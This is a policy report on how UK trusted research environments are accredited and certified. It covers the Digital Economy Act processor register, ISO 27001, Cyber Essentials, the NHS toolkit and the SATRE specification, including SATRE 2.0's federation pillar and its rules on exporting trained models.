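| Processor | Function | Valid until | Security grade | Capability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Health and Care Wales | Preparation | February 2027 | Capable | Capable |
| Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre | Preparation | December 2026 | Capable | Capable |
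| Electronic Data Research and Innovation Service (Scotland) | Provision | December 2026 | Capable | Maturing |
| Health Informatics Centre, Dundee | Both | March 2031 | Capable | Capable |
| Integrated Data Service (ONS) | Provision | September 2028 | Capable | Capable |
| National Records of Scotland | Preparation | December 2026 | Capable | Maturing |
| Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency, Census Office | Preparation | June 2030 | Capable | Capable |
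| Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency, Research Support Unit | Both | June 2029 | Capable | Capable |
| ONS Data Access Platform | Preparation | March 2030 | Capable | Maturing |
| ONS Secure Research Service | Provision | June 2029 | Capable | Capable |
| SAIL Databank (Wales) | Both | September 2030 | Capable | Maturing |
| UK Data Archive | Both | March 2030 | Capable | Capable |
| UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration | Both | March 2028 | Capable | Maturing |

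The Panel can extend accreditation beyond the five-year limit. Edinburgh's accreditation began in March 2020, and the Panel extended it by 21 months to the end of 2026, although a full review was also completed in December 2025. All three partners in the Scottish National Safe Haven are due for full re-accreditation in December 2026.

All 13 processors have the same security grade, so the grades don't help anyone choose between them. The overall grade also leaves out differences in the individual ratings. In 2023 the assessors rated SAIL Mature on 12 security controls and Capable on three, and graded it Capable overall. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 7 December 2023* (2023) show the same overall grade for the Secure Research Service, with nine areas Mature and six Capable. The Authority warns against using the capability grade alone to compare processors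 that do different work.

### The Integrated Data Service

ONS built the Integrated Data Service, a cloud-based TRE, to replace its Secure Research Service. The new service had audits in February and June 2023, according to a letter from the National Statistician in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025). After the second audit, the Panel told the service to resolve its security and capability problems and come back. The Panel accredited it for provision in September. The assessors graded 14 security areas Capable and five Mature. They graded staffing, one of the five capability areas, Maturing and the other four Capable.

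In ADR UK's *Integrated Data Service achieves accreditation* (2023), the programme's head of strategy said that accreditation formally recognised the platform as safe, secure and compliant with the Five Safes. The Panel had decided only that the service's controls were good enough for storing de-identified data and giving accredited researchers access to them. The service would have needed a further accreditation to prepare data. At the same meeting, the UK Statistics Authority recorded that the Panel and ONS's security staff still had to work out how accreditation should take account of cloud services.

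Accreditation did not mean that the Integrated Data Service (IDS) was ready to replace the Secure Research Service (SRS). In March 2024 government assessors rated the IDS amber against the standard for public digital services (*Integrated Data Service (ONS)*, 2024). ONS had planned to close the SRS to new projects that September, but dropped the date after reviewing whether the IDS could meet users' needs (ONS, *An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS*).

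Data owners could still refuse to take part. In the letter, the National Statistician attributed the programme's "red" delivery rating mainly to the difficulty of getting owners' permission for analysis. By March 2025 ONS had spent about £223.7 million on the programme, according to ONS's *FOI reference* (2025). In July 2025 the service had 29 live projects and had hosted 205 analysts, only 20 of them from outside government. According to the letter, most of the money had gone on infrastructure that ONS also uses for other work, so the total is not the cost of those projects alone.

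That same month ONS stopped accepting new applications for external research and said it would run the Secure Research Service indefinitely, as ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) reported. In the autumn ONS closed the programme as part of a wider move of about 150 roles into economic statistics and surveys. Some of the infrastructure, including the researcher accreditation system, remains in use.

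The Panel heard in September 2025 that existing projects would continue and that the service wanted to stay accredited for external collaborations and possible future needs. The Panel agreed to continue the accreditation and to review it again if the service's function changed. The UK Statistics Authority minuted the accreditation as covering both preparation and provision, but the register lists only provision. The register entry shows that the service's controls passed their latest review, but not that the service has closed to new outside researchers.

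### What the assessors test and what they take on trust

The accreditation process is good at exposing disorganised operators, because an organisation that cannot say which projects it hosts, who has access or which agreement covers a dataset will struggle to produce the required evidence. Regular reviews make it harder to assemble good paperwork once and then neglect it. The Panel was willing to send back even a flagship ONS service.

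The assessors learn less about how well a system would withstand a determined insider. Under their published procedure, they read documents, interview staff, inspect records and look round the site, but they don't try to break in or smuggle data out. Applicants must provide evidence of outside security reviews, so the assessors rely on someone else's tests. They also rely on operators to notice and report their own incidents.

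The assessors consider only the systems and procedures that an operator uses for work under the Act. An accredited organisation could run a second environment with much weaker controls for other work, and the assessment would not cover it. The Panel noted in 2023 that, even within the scheme, processors may apply the framework differently. In 2025 its chair pointed out that nobody regularly collected feedback from researchers.

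The scheme's limited independence is another weakness, since ONS is the Authority's executive office and also runs three of the 13 processors. When the Panel accredited the Integrated Data Service, the security assessor also came from ONS. The Panel's outside members provide a check, but they depend heavily on the assessors' report.

The 2026 draft of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* criteria would close some of these gaps. Processors would have to disclose relevant past security incidents even if no regulator had acted on them, report actual or suspected breaches without undue delay, and take reasonable steps to detect researchers who use a virtual private network to hide that they are abroad. The draft also widens "sensitivity" to cover any data whose misuse could harm the public interest. However, it drops the explicit line about security clearance for processors' staff and relies on general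 government standards for personnel security.

The UK Statistics Authority is working with the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England to extend the framework to the NHS's secure data environments. In December 2025 the Authority told the Panel it would prefer a single accreditation for NHS environments and those already under the framework, with health requirements "bolted on" where needed. The health secretary would accredit the NHS environments, and the Panel would only advise. The plan covers only operators, so researchers and projects would still need separate approval.

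## Security certificates required of operators

Accreditation under the Digital Economy Act covers only work done under the Act, so owners of hospital records or infection data need other evidence that an operator keeps data secure. They usually ask for an ISO 27001 certificate, a Cyber Essentials certificate or a pass in the NHS Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT). Processors accredited under the Act also need certificates of this kind, because one of its security controls requires them.

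### ISO 27001

An ISO 27001 auditor examines the policies, responsibilities and routines that make up an organisation's system for managing security risks. The organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls. It then checks these against Annex A, the standard's reference list of controls, to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything, and records the result in a Statement of Applicability. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two certified operators can protect similar data in different ways.

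The auditor works for a certification body, which in the UK should be accredited by UKAS. A certificate lasts three years. Auditors normally return each year for a shorter surveillance audit and carry out a fuller audit before renewal.

BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the Health Informatics Centre at the University of Dundee covers the management system behind the centre's TRE, patient recruitment, data collection, data entry and web applications, all at one address. It gives the version of the Statement of Applicability, which a data owner would have to read to learn which controls the centre uses. Its small print limits it to the management system and excludes the centre's products and services. BSI has therefore certified how the centre manages security, which is weaker than certifying that its TRE could withstand an attack.

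ISO 27001 also has little to do with research outputs. The Scottish National Safe Haven's SATRE self-assessment matches its controls to each requirement, but lists no ISO 27001 control for approving what leaves the environment or for deciding who may take data out. For the requirement to have a documented disclosure-control process, it cites only a general ISO control on written operating procedures. An auditor could confirm that staff have a procedure for checking tables without judging whether it would catch one that reveals confidential information.

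The current edition of the standard replaced the 2013 edition in October 2022. The reference list shrank from 114 controls to 93, mostly through reorganisation. Of the 93, 58 are updated versions of old controls, 24 merge old controls and 11 are new. The new ones cover subjects such as cloud services, deletion of information and monitoring for unusual activity.

*Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022), from IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, said that moving from the 2013 edition of the standard need not significantly affect certified organisations. The extra audit could take as little as half a day and be done remotely, but auditors could not rely on documents alone. Certification bodies had until 31 October 2025 to move their clients to the new edition, according to UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*. Under the IAF rules, any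 remaining certificates to the 2013 edition then had to expire or be withdrawn.

### Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed scheme with the much narrower purpose of stopping common attacks over the internet. The National Cyber Security Centre's requirements document, *Cyber Essentials* (2026), groups the controls under five headings: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. Unlike ISO 27001, the scheme gives every applicant the same requirements.

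For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation completes a questionnaire, a director or board member signs it, and an outside certification body marks it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit, in which an assessor tests a sample of devices. Both certificates last a year. Under rules that took effect for new applicants in late April 2026, an organisation fails automatically if it does not use multi-factor authentication on every cloud service that offers it, or does not install critical updates within 14 days.

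A certificate should cover the organisation's whole IT infrastructure, but it can cover only a separately managed part with its own network boundary. An applicant cannot leave out its cloud services or choose a scope with no end-user devices. Applicants must now describe any parts they exclude, but these descriptions will stay private, according to *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. A data owner can therefore read what a certificate covers, but may have to ask the operator what it leaves out.

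Even a Plus certificate leaves much untested. The scheme recommends backups but does not require them. The custom-built parts of web applications are out of scope, which could include much of a TRE's login portal. Computers that belong to contractors or customers are also out of scope, and those of researchers from other institutions probably are too. The operator must still confirm that all these computers are configured correctly. Neither level of the scheme covers who may use the data or for what purpose.

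A certificate also reflects an organisation's security only on the day it is issued. IASME found that a small number of organisations had passed the Cyber Essentials Plus audit by installing missing updates only on the sampled devices. Assessors now retest the original sample along with a new random one, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate.

### The NHS toolkit

The DSPT is an online self-assessment that every organisation with access to NHS patient data and systems must complete each year. It originally tested organisations against ten standards set by the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patient information. The standards cover matters such as staff training, access to records, unsupported software and suppliers' contracts.

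In September 2024 NHS England began moving large organisations to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), the National Cyber Security Centre's framework for essential services. NHS England's *Changes to the DSPT for large NHS Organisations in 2024-25* explains that these organisations used to report against a list of prescribed controls. They now judge how far they have achieved broader outcomes, such as managing identities and access, and have more freedom in how they achieve them. The health version launched with 47 outcomes, of which 39 came from the national framework and eight covered using and sharing information appropriately.

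An organisation rates each outcome "Not Achieved", "Partially Achieved" or "Achieved". NHS England sets a minimum for each outcome and type of organisation, and an organisation that reaches all its minimums gets "Standards Met". The minimum can be "Not Achieved" for outcomes that describe capabilities only very advanced organisations have, so an organisation can get "Standards Met" without achieving every outcome.

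NHS trusts, regional health boards and national health bodies were the first to move to the version of the Data Security and Protection Toolkit based on the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). Some independent providers and genomics organisations followed in 2025–26. Universities still answer a prescribed list of assertions and evidence items, according to NHS England's *Outcomes, Assertions and Evidence items for the Data Security and Protection Toolkit* (2026). The 2026–27 toolkit follows version 4.0 of the CAF, and organisations must complete it by 30 June 2027.

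Large NHS bodies must also commission an independent audit of part of their self-assessment. NHS England's *DSPT Audit 26-27 Areas of Mandatory Audit* (2026) lists 11 outcomes that auditors must examine, and the organisation picks a twelfth. IT suppliers have a separate list, which includes whether they have carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Neither list covers universities, which run many TREs.

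A university can also narrow the scope. University of Oxford's *NHS Data Security and Protection Toolkit application* tells research groups to register as a "researcher/department", because registering the whole university would bring all its health and social care data into scope. The narrower entry also has fewer requirements. Registering this way is sensible if the group really works in a separate, tightly controlled system, and it can make the result more informative. NHS England's *University of Surrey* entry, for instance, covers only the university's TRE, which reported "Standards exceeded" for 2024–25. But a data owner has to check which entry it is reading.

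### What the UK Health Security Agency accepts

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) holds data on infectious diseases and other threats to health. Its *Approval standards and guidelines* require anyone applying for data that UKHSA classes as "Protected" to have either a toolkit result of at least "Standards Met" or a current ISO 27001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited certification body. Every organisation that will process the data on the applicant's behalf must meet the same requirement.

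Security certification can involve more than one organisation even for a single TRE. The Hull Data Safe Haven, for example, runs on a platform supplied by Aro. The haven's *Security and Assurance* page cites a toolkit result for the university's trials unit and an ISO 27001 certificate for Aro, so the two could qualify by different routes.

UKHSA's standard, last updated in August 2025, still specified the 2013 edition for the ISO route in June 2026. UKHSA also refuses expired certificates, and all certificates to that edition had expired by the end of October 2025. Taken literally, these rules mean that no operator can now qualify through the ISO route and that Dundee's certificate to the 2022 edition would not count. UKHSA presumably accepts the newer edition in practice, but an operator would be wise to ask.

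The two routes provide different evidence. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an independent auditor has examined the organisation, but against controls the organisation chose. A toolkit result means that the organisation has met requirements written for patient data, but a university may have assessed itself. UKHSA's standard requires an ISO certificate to show its scope and be valid for the places where the work will happen. For the toolkit, it requires only an organisation code, an up-to-date assessment and the grade.

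The Health Research Authority (HRA), which handles applications to use confidential patient information without consent, relies less on a toolkit grade than UKHSA does. Its *Security assurances required for applications to the CAG* states that for such work in England a self-assessed grade is not sufficient, and that NHS England must review the organisation's submission every year. A university's self-assessed grade could therefore satisfy UKHSA but not the HRA. The HRA is more flexible with research sponsors outside the NHS. Its *Appendix 1 summary of key national standards supporting digital and data assurance* treats ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus as examples of equivalent frameworks.

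NHS Digital's *Data sharing standard 2a*, which governs applications for national NHS data, also accepts either the toolkit or ISO 27001. However, NHS security staff must first decide whether the certificate is relevant to the application. They can also approve an operator's own security policy for the system. An organisation that does not meet the toolkit's standards may still get data if it agrees to an improvement plan. This takes more staff time than UKHSA's approach, but staff are more likely to notice when a certificate's scope does not match the work.

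### One operator and its assessors

Dundee's Health Informatics Centre is an example of an operator subject to several assessments. It holds an ISO 27001 certificate, so it can expect an audit about once a year. It is also an accredited processor graded Capable, so the UK Statistics Authority's assessors review its security and capability every year. UKHSA would accept its ISO certificate, subject to the problem with editions. NHS Digital's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) guidance notes on security* call the toolkit the preferred form of assurance for national NHS data, and using it would mean another submission each year.

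Different security schemes require much of the same evidence. The Scottish National Safe Haven has mapped ISO 27001 controls to those under the Digital Economy Act. SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre (HIC), University of Dundee* self-assessment cites toolkit outcomes for policies and assurance, and NHS England's audit list includes closely similar items on equipment and access.

| Subject | ISO 27001 | Digital Economy Act security controls | NHS toolkit (CAF version) |
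|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Approval by managers and planned reviews (5.1) | Approval, communication and review (B-1 to B-3) | Development and implementation (B1a, B1b) |
| Equipment and data | Inventory with named owners (5.9) | Registers with regular risk assessments (E-1, E-2) | Asset management (A3a) |
| User access | Rules based on security needs (5.15) | Approval, regular review and removal (F-1 to F-5) | Identity and access management (B2d) |
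| Outside checks | Independent review at planned intervals (5.35) | Internal and external reviews (O-6, O-7) | Assurance (A2b) |

An operator could use the same record of who has access, and when managers last reviewed that access, for all three schemes, but would still have to present it to different assessors, in different formats and at different times of year. Some operators reduce the work by designing one procedure to satisfy several schemes. Genes & Health, a genetics research programme, requires all users to take an NHS data security course and accept a code of conduct. Its *Prerequisites* page links both steps to the programme's Cyber Essentials, toolkit and ISO 27001 status.

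Not all the assessments are duplicates, however. The Authority's capability assessors examine output checking, for which the Scottish operator found little to cite in ISO 27001. A data owner that accepted an ISO certificate in place of the capability assessment would lose that check. Johnston and colleagues have tried to show where the schemes overlap by mapping the main UK frameworks into one table, built around SATRE. An earlier version, the *SATRE Centric Control Alignment Table for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), carries a warning that it is unofficial and not endorsed by any of the bodies behind the frameworks. The table can help an operator organise its evidence, but it does not oblige assessors to accept each other's findings.

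### Recognition in the United States and Europe

ISO 27001 has some value abroad. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires researchers to keep controlled-access human genomic data on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard. BioGrid's *Linking Patient Data to Discovery* reports that NIH accepts ISO 27001 as an alternative for collaborators outside the US, and that a shortage of suitable TREs has disrupted genomic analysis in Australia. BioGrid runs a TRE there and has an interest in making that case, and it cites the April 2026 sale of UK Biobank data in support. Although ISO 27001 is widely recognised, the platform BioGrid uses holds it alongside Cyber Essentials Plus, a separate privacy certificate and HITRUST, a health-data security certificate.

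Certificates matter less under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law whose main rules on reusing health data for research apply from 2029. The law sets requirements for the secure processing environment itself. Only people named in a data permit may use it, the operator must log their activity and keep the logs for at least a year, and users may download only non-personal data. The public bodies that grant permits must also ensure regular audits. An ISO 27001 certificate could help an operator show that it meets some of these requirements but would not replace them. The *EOSC ENTRUST D13.4 blueprint*, from a project to create a European network of TREs, maps the EU environments to DARE UK's design for linking TREs, but this technical match would not oblige a European body to accept a British approval.

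### Evidence on breaches

There is little good evidence that certification reduces breaches. The UK government cites insurance data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer claims. This is encouraging, but organisations choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already have been more careful. Insurance claims are also a poor measure for TREs, because a researcher could copy out sensitive records without causing the kind of loss that leads to a claim.

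UKHSA and NHS England give no breach rates in their guidance to support their reliance on ISO 27001 or the toolkit. Breach rates would be hard to compare fairly from reported incidents alone, since an organisation that improves its monitoring may report more breaches because it detects more. Some of the data for a better study may already exist, because IASME and the National Cyber Security Centre use findings from breach investigations when they revise Cyber Essentials each year.

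## DARE UK and the SATRE specification

DARE UK began in July 2021 with the aim of developing a coordinated national infrastructure for research on sensitive data. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, pays for the programme, and Health Data Research UK and ADR UK help to deliver it. When the programme began, operators had been building TREs separately for a decade or more. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a mixture of dissimilar environments that made data harder to find, share and use.

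Operators had to piece together what a good TRE looked like from legislation, guidance and general security standards. The introduction to SATRE attributes inconsistent governance and researchers' difficulty working across environments to this. ISO 27001, one of the general standards, has a control on preventing data leaks, but operators have to work out for themselves that this means stopping researchers from copying records through a remote desktop's clipboard. The accreditation scheme under the Digital Economy Act is closer to what TREs do, but it covers only work under the Act.

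### The December 2022 workshop

At a workshop in December 2022, research software engineers who work on TREs discussed whether one minimum standard could suit every kind of data, and who should write it, maintain it and accredit operators against it. Their notes, the RSE TRE Community's *Breakout*, list features that TREs already had in common but nobody had yet written down as requirements, such as standardised logins and systems for moving data in and out.

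The standard had to cover more than health data. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, mostly handled other kinds, including financial and government data. It had worked hard on sorting data into tiers, because it might not be able to rely on the Five Safes as much as other TREs and so depended more on technical controls. The Natural Environment Research Council was also looking into a TRE for environmental data.

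The participants suggested that a community body could own and maintain the standard, much as volunteers maintain the technical standards of the internet, or that DARE UK's working groups could take it on. Checking compliance looked harder, because no automated test could check everything. The RSE TRE Community notes also predict that the NHS would want the final say over its own data.

One proposal was to let an operator that used a standard, known codebase skip part of its accreditation, so that nobody had to repeat a full audit of the same technology. The notes mention the Digital Economy Act as a possible route. They also record an objection that the discussion focused too much on code and too little on governance. That objection seems right, because two operators can install identical software and run it very differently.

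The notes don't record any agreement on who should accredit. The SATRE project, which started a few months later, settled who would write the standard but not who would do the accrediting.

### How SATRE 1.0 was written

SATRE was one of the "driver projects" in DARE UK's first phase. The team came from the University of Dundee, the Alan Turing Institute, University College London, Ulster University and Research Data Scotland, and two members of the public helped lead it. Cole, Sood and colleagues report in *SATRE* that 105 people from about 60 organisations completed a survey. The team also held six public engagement sessions and 14 online "Collaboration Cafés", which drew up to 75 participants.

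The team released version 1.0 of SATRE in October 2023, after eight months of work. It came with evaluations of two TREs, one at the Alan Turing Institute and one at Dundee's Health Informatics Centre. Both organisations had helped to write the specification. Their involvement made the specification practical and probably made other operators more willing to accept it. It also means that the mandatory requirements largely reflect what established operators already did.

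The specification started with four broad pillars: information governance, computing technology, data management, and supporting capabilities such as finance and legal advice. Each pillar contains capabilities, and each capability contains statements that an operator can assess. For example, "output management" is a capability within data management, and one of its statements requires a documented process for checking outputs.

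Sood and colleagues count 28 capabilities and 160 statements in SATRE, while Cole and colleagues count 29 capabilities. The project's final report and later summaries either list 75 statements as mandatory or omit the number. The specification has four more statements that are mandatory only in some circumstances. For example, a TRE must track physical equipment only if it has any.

The team also published a reference architecture, a set of diagrams showing the roles, processes, software and data that each capability needs. SATRE's diagrams include one view arranged by the Five Safes. Neither the diagrams nor the specification prescribes which products an operator should buy.

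### Grading and scoring

Each statement is mandatory, recommended or optional, and a TRE is non-compliant only if it scores 0 on a mandatory statement. A score of 1 means the TRE meets the requirement but has substantial scope for improvement, and a score of 2 means it meets the requirement well, though it may still have room to improve. An operator can mark "not applicable" on any recommended or optional statement, and on the few mandatory statements that are conditional.

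Under SATRE's method, a TRE meets a capability if it meets every mandatory statement in it, meets a pillar if it meets every capability in that pillar, and meets the specification if it meets every pillar. Strong encryption therefore can't make up for the lack of an output-checking process. Recommended and optional statements don't affect the result.

The current version of SATRE only recommends penetration tests and backups, and it makes physical protection optional. An operator could skip all three and still be compliant, unless a law or a contract required them.

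SATRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that an evaluation could take around two days if the right staff are available. Two working days allow about five or six minutes for each statement in the specification. That is enough for staff to record what they know and find the relevant document, but leaves little time to test whether a control works. According to SATRE's guidance, compliance alone does not ensure effectiveness.

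### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 came out in June 2026. Its main addition is a fifth pillar, on federation, which means several TREs working together so that researchers can use data held by more than one organisation. The table compares the two versions and counts conditional statements as mandatory.

| Pillar | Statements in 1.0 | Mandatory in 1.0 | Statements in 2.0 | Mandatory in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
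| Information governance | 42 | 32 | 46 | 35 |
| Computing technology and information security | 61 | 24 | 62 | 25 |
| Data management | 36 | 16 | 39 | 16 |
| Supporting capabilities | 21 | 7 | 17 | 4 |
| Federation | – | – | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 160 | 79 | 185 | 95 |

The project's website, SATRE, gives the number of new federation statements as 23 rather than 21. Either way, most of the growth comes from federation. A TRE that works alone must meet 80 mandatory statements, one more than before, and five of these are conditional.

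Some of the other changes in the table come from moving statements between pillars. The four on public involvement, for example, moved from supporting capabilities to information governance. Only six statements in the original pillars are new, and two of these are mandatory. One requires operators to keep security logs and review them for suspicious activity. SATRE's guidance adds that operators must protect the logs against tampering and that the logs should cover at least logins, administrators' actions, configuration changes, and data access or export. The other requires TREs that hold data about the public to provide those data for research that benefits the public.

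Some of the wording also became stricter. Version 1.0 had a conditional mandatory statement that members of the public "should be included" in a TRE's operations or oversight. The new wording is that they "must be effectively involved", and under the guidance they should be able to influence decisions.

### Federation

In a federation, a weakness at one operator can expose another's data. Most of the new statements therefore place duties on the group. Its members must agree a common set of rules, which can include outside standards such as ISO 27001, and each TRE must allow audits of its compliance. Members must also share information about incidents that affect the others, and regularly test a joint procedure for responding to them.

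Several SATRE statements would reduce repeated approvals. A federation must agree on the training and competence it requires of users, keep a register of approved projects that every member can consult, and agree on what counts as a safe output. SATRE's guidance gives the example of an output that one TRE has approved and the others recognise. Members that assess risk differently must establish that their methods are equivalent.

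SATRE's provisions on federation are the closest it comes to mutual recognition between operators, but they apply only to TREs that choose to federate with each other. The members decide how strict their common rules should be and who audits them. A group of careful operators and a group of careless ones could both comply, as long as each group had agreed its rules and followed the required procedures.

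DARE UK's announcement of version 2.0 reports that participants at two community events wrote hundreds of suggestions for the federation pillar. It expresses surprise at how much organisations with different systems and attitudes to risk already agreed on the fundamentals. This is encouraging, though participants may be more inclined to agree about federation than operators who did not attend.

### AI models as outputs

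Version 1.0 already required a policy for outputs that nobody can check by hand, such as very large numeric files. Version 2.0 explicitly applies this requirement to trained machine-learning models, because they may have memorised sensitive records. The operator's policy must address whether researchers may export models and, if so, which technical controls must be in place before approval.

A new recommended statement moves part of the decision to the start of any project in which a team intends to train or fine-tune a model on sensitive data. Before work begins, the operator should agree a plan with the team that covers the kinds of model the TRE supports, the conditions for export and any extra precautions. For a model that will go into operational use, the TRE may also require a register of where it is used and a plan for retiring it. Early agreement could spare a team months of work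 on a model that it can never export.

An optional statement suggests that TREs keep a machine-readable record of the thresholds, rules and software versions they applied when checking each output for release, so that an auditor could later find out why a particular file was released.

SATRE doesn't specify which tests a model must pass or how much memorisation is acceptable. One operator could ban all exports and another could allow them after a light check, and both would have the policy that the mandatory statement requires. It may have been wise not to fix a threshold, because the methods for checking models were immature when DARE UK surveyed them in 2024. But a data owner still has to read the policy, since the score only shows that one exists. The guidance covers models that reveal their training data, but not models whose abilities are dangerous in themselves.

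### The National Safe Haven's self-assessment

SATRE's community website publishes a self-assessment by the Scottish National Safe Haven, dated 21 July 2026. It is unusually informative because it lists, for each SATRE statement, the matching controls in ISO 27001 and in the two Digital Economy Act control sets for processors, one on security and one on research capability.

Statement 1.2.4 of SATRE requires an operator to audit its organisation against relevant requirements and standards. The safe haven matches this statement to two ISO 27001 controls. One requires an independent review of security at planned intervals or after significant changes, and the other requires regular reviews of whether the organisation follows its own policies.

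The Act's security controls are similar. O-6 requires internal reviews, O-7 requires external ones, and O-8 requires the operator to maintain a relevant certification, such as ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials Plus. An ISO certificate can therefore help to satisfy the Act's controls and, through them or directly, SATRE's statement on audit. The certificate, the Act's controls and SATRE's statement would then all rest partly on the same auditor's visit.

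The capability controls match much less closely. The safe haven cites controls on keeping project records, making ethics processes auditable, recording legal agreements and telling the accrediting body about changes. These would give an auditor something to inspect or keep an accreditor informed, but none requires an audit. So even where all three rulebooks have an entry, the entries may not be equivalent.

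The table counts the matches across all 160 statements, including those that the safe haven describes as partial or implicit.

| Where the safe haven found a match | Statements |
|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | 76 |
| Digital Economy Act security controls | 62 |
| Digital Economy Act capability controls | 70 |
| Both ISO 27001 and the Act's security controls | 55 |
| All three | 21 |
| The Act's capability controls only | 34 |
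| None | 41 |

Another two statements have only a doubtful link to the capability controls, which the safe haven marks "N/A".

Of the 62 statements that match the Act's security controls, 55 also match ISO 27001, so an operator that prepares evidence for both does much of the work twice. A further 34 statements match only the capability controls. They cover subjects such as the software available to researchers, the movement of data in and out, and support for users.

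The mapping probably understates the overlap. The safe haven lists no security control under the Act that matches SATRE's statement on penetration testing, yet elsewhere it quotes control K-3, which requires effective penetration testing and copies of the reports. It also finds no match for recording who accessed which dataset and when, although control I-5 covers logs of user activity. A different assessor would get somewhat different totals.

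Only eight of the 41 unmatched statements are mandatory. They require the operator to:

- have a procedure for allocating computing resources among projects
- make sure that projects' needs will not cause overspending
- be able to replace a non-compliant TRE with a compliant one
- state which categories of data the TRE can support
- document all features of the TRE
- identify and plan for the goods and services it needs
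- include a range of perspectives in public engagement
- include members of the public in operations or oversight

The last two do not apply to a TRE without personal data. The unmatched recommended statements include providing specialised processors for machine learning, regularly verifying the system's configuration, and publishing details of security testing. Many of the unmatched statements are about whether a TRE is useful, affordable or accountable to the public, and a security auditor has little reason to examine these things.

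The safe haven tended to give itself lower scores on statements with no match in the three rulebooks. It met all 79 mandatory statements, scoring 2 on 69 of them and 1 on the other ten. Seven of those ten are among the eight mandatory statements with no match. It also gave itself a 0 on 13 recommended or optional statements. Twelve of these have no match, and the thirteenth has one of the doubtful links.

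So the safe haven rates itself highest in the areas that outside assessors already examine. This may be because assessments work, with operators improving whatever an assessor will check, or because the unmatched statements matter less to a small team with limited money. A single self-assessment can't distinguish between these explanations, but an accreditor that wanted to know what SATRE adds could usefully start with the unmatched statements.

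Some of the zeros do concern security. The safe haven scored 0 both on being able to check whether its configuration is valid and on doing so regularly, but 2 on being able to replace a non-compliant system. It may well be able to rebuild the system quickly, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

The published assessment gives readers little help in judging the scores. SATRE's method recommends justifying each score and, where relevant, suggesting improvements. As justification, the safe haven quoted the matching controls, which describe what an operator ought to do rather than what this one does. It left the improvements column blank. A data owner can see that the safe haven gave itself a 2 for output checking, but not who checks the outputs or how.

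The safe haven also used version 1.1, although version 2.0 had come out the month before. According to SATRE's *Changes* (2025), version 1.1 did not change the content of the original specification. The assessment therefore doesn't cover federation, and the safe haven's score of 2 for its policy on uncheckable outputs doesn't reflect the later explicit requirement to address trained models.

### TREvolution and the early adopters

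After the driver projects, DARE UK set up TREvolution to turn those projects' early standards and tools into versions that TREs could use routinely. DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)* describes SATRE as the foundation for all of TREvolution's products, which include tools for federated analysis and semi-automated output checking.

DARE UK then paid "early adopters" to try these products in working environments. It reports that £1.86 million from UK Research and Innovation supported six projects, although it lists reports from seven, and enabled more than ten TREs to take part. DARE UK assigned four projects (FOCUS-5, FRIDGE, PANORAMA and VISTA) to assess SATRE 2.0 and recommend changes. Other projects worked on federation at the SAIL Databank in Wales and on ways to check more outputs with less manual work.

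DARE UK's overview concludes that the early adopters helped to improve national standards and research capabilities. It gives no figures for time saved, faults found or statements changed, and leaves the detail to the individual project reports. This conclusion shows that TREs were willing to test the products together, but by itself it isn't evidence that SATRE made any TRE safer or easier to approve.

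DARE UK has also arranged for work on the specification to continue after its project funding ends. Under a charter published by DARE UK (2025), an interest group maintains SATRE, promotes it abroad and passes on international feedback so that the community can decide what to adopt. DARE UK plans a Spanish translation and better tools for self-assessment. EOSC-ENTRUST, the European project on linking TREs, already uses SATRE as a point of comparison, although Li and Cole cautioned in *SATRE Introduction* that the specification might or might not be ideal for European environments.

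### Whether the NHS requires SATRE

Parts of the health service use SATRE. Li and Cole's slides state that all Scottish TREs are evaluating themselves against it and that England's network of secure data environments uses it as a baseline. SATRE's list of published examples includes the Scottish national and regional safe havens and one of the English environments, in the East of England.

However, there is no clear evidence that any NHS body makes SATRE a condition of holding data, which would go further than using it as a baseline. The closest thing is a draft accreditation for NHS secure data environments, which Johnston and colleagues list as a separate framework alongside ISO 27001 and the Digital Economy Act. The workshop's prediction that the NHS would want the final say looks accurate, because the health secretary would make the decisions under the UK Statistics Authority's plan for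 these environments.

SATRE could still influence that accreditation. The paper's ten authors include staff from the Department of Health and Social Care, the Authority and ONS. Their table of matching controls covers the draft accreditation, and they tried the table at Dundee's Health Informatics Centre and the East of England environment. They report that it exposed gaps and helped with continuous improvement. Several of them work at Dundee, which leads SATRE, so this is best read as the developers' own account.

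The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) may eventually matter more. The government established it in 2025 to make NHS data easier for approved researchers to use. In December 2026 HDRS announced £7.2 million for 11 projects, one of which is meant to prepare for a national network of secure environments for children's health data. Its *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) says researchers will analyse the data "in secure environments", subject to appropriate approvals, safeguards and controls. This wording does not commit the service to a particular standard.

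Elsewhere, a SATRE score may not count. UKHSA accepts a toolkit result or an ISO 27001 certificate for its protected data, so an operator with only a SATRE score, however high, would not qualify. For now, SATRE is best seen as a way for operators that want NHS data to prepare for other assessments.

### Formal accreditation or community self-assessment

Version 1.0 of SATRE suggested that the specification might later have tiers of accreditation, depending on whether an operator met only the mandatory statements or also the recommended and optional ones. Version 2.0 has no tiers, and the current guidance states that operators cannot be formally accredited against it.

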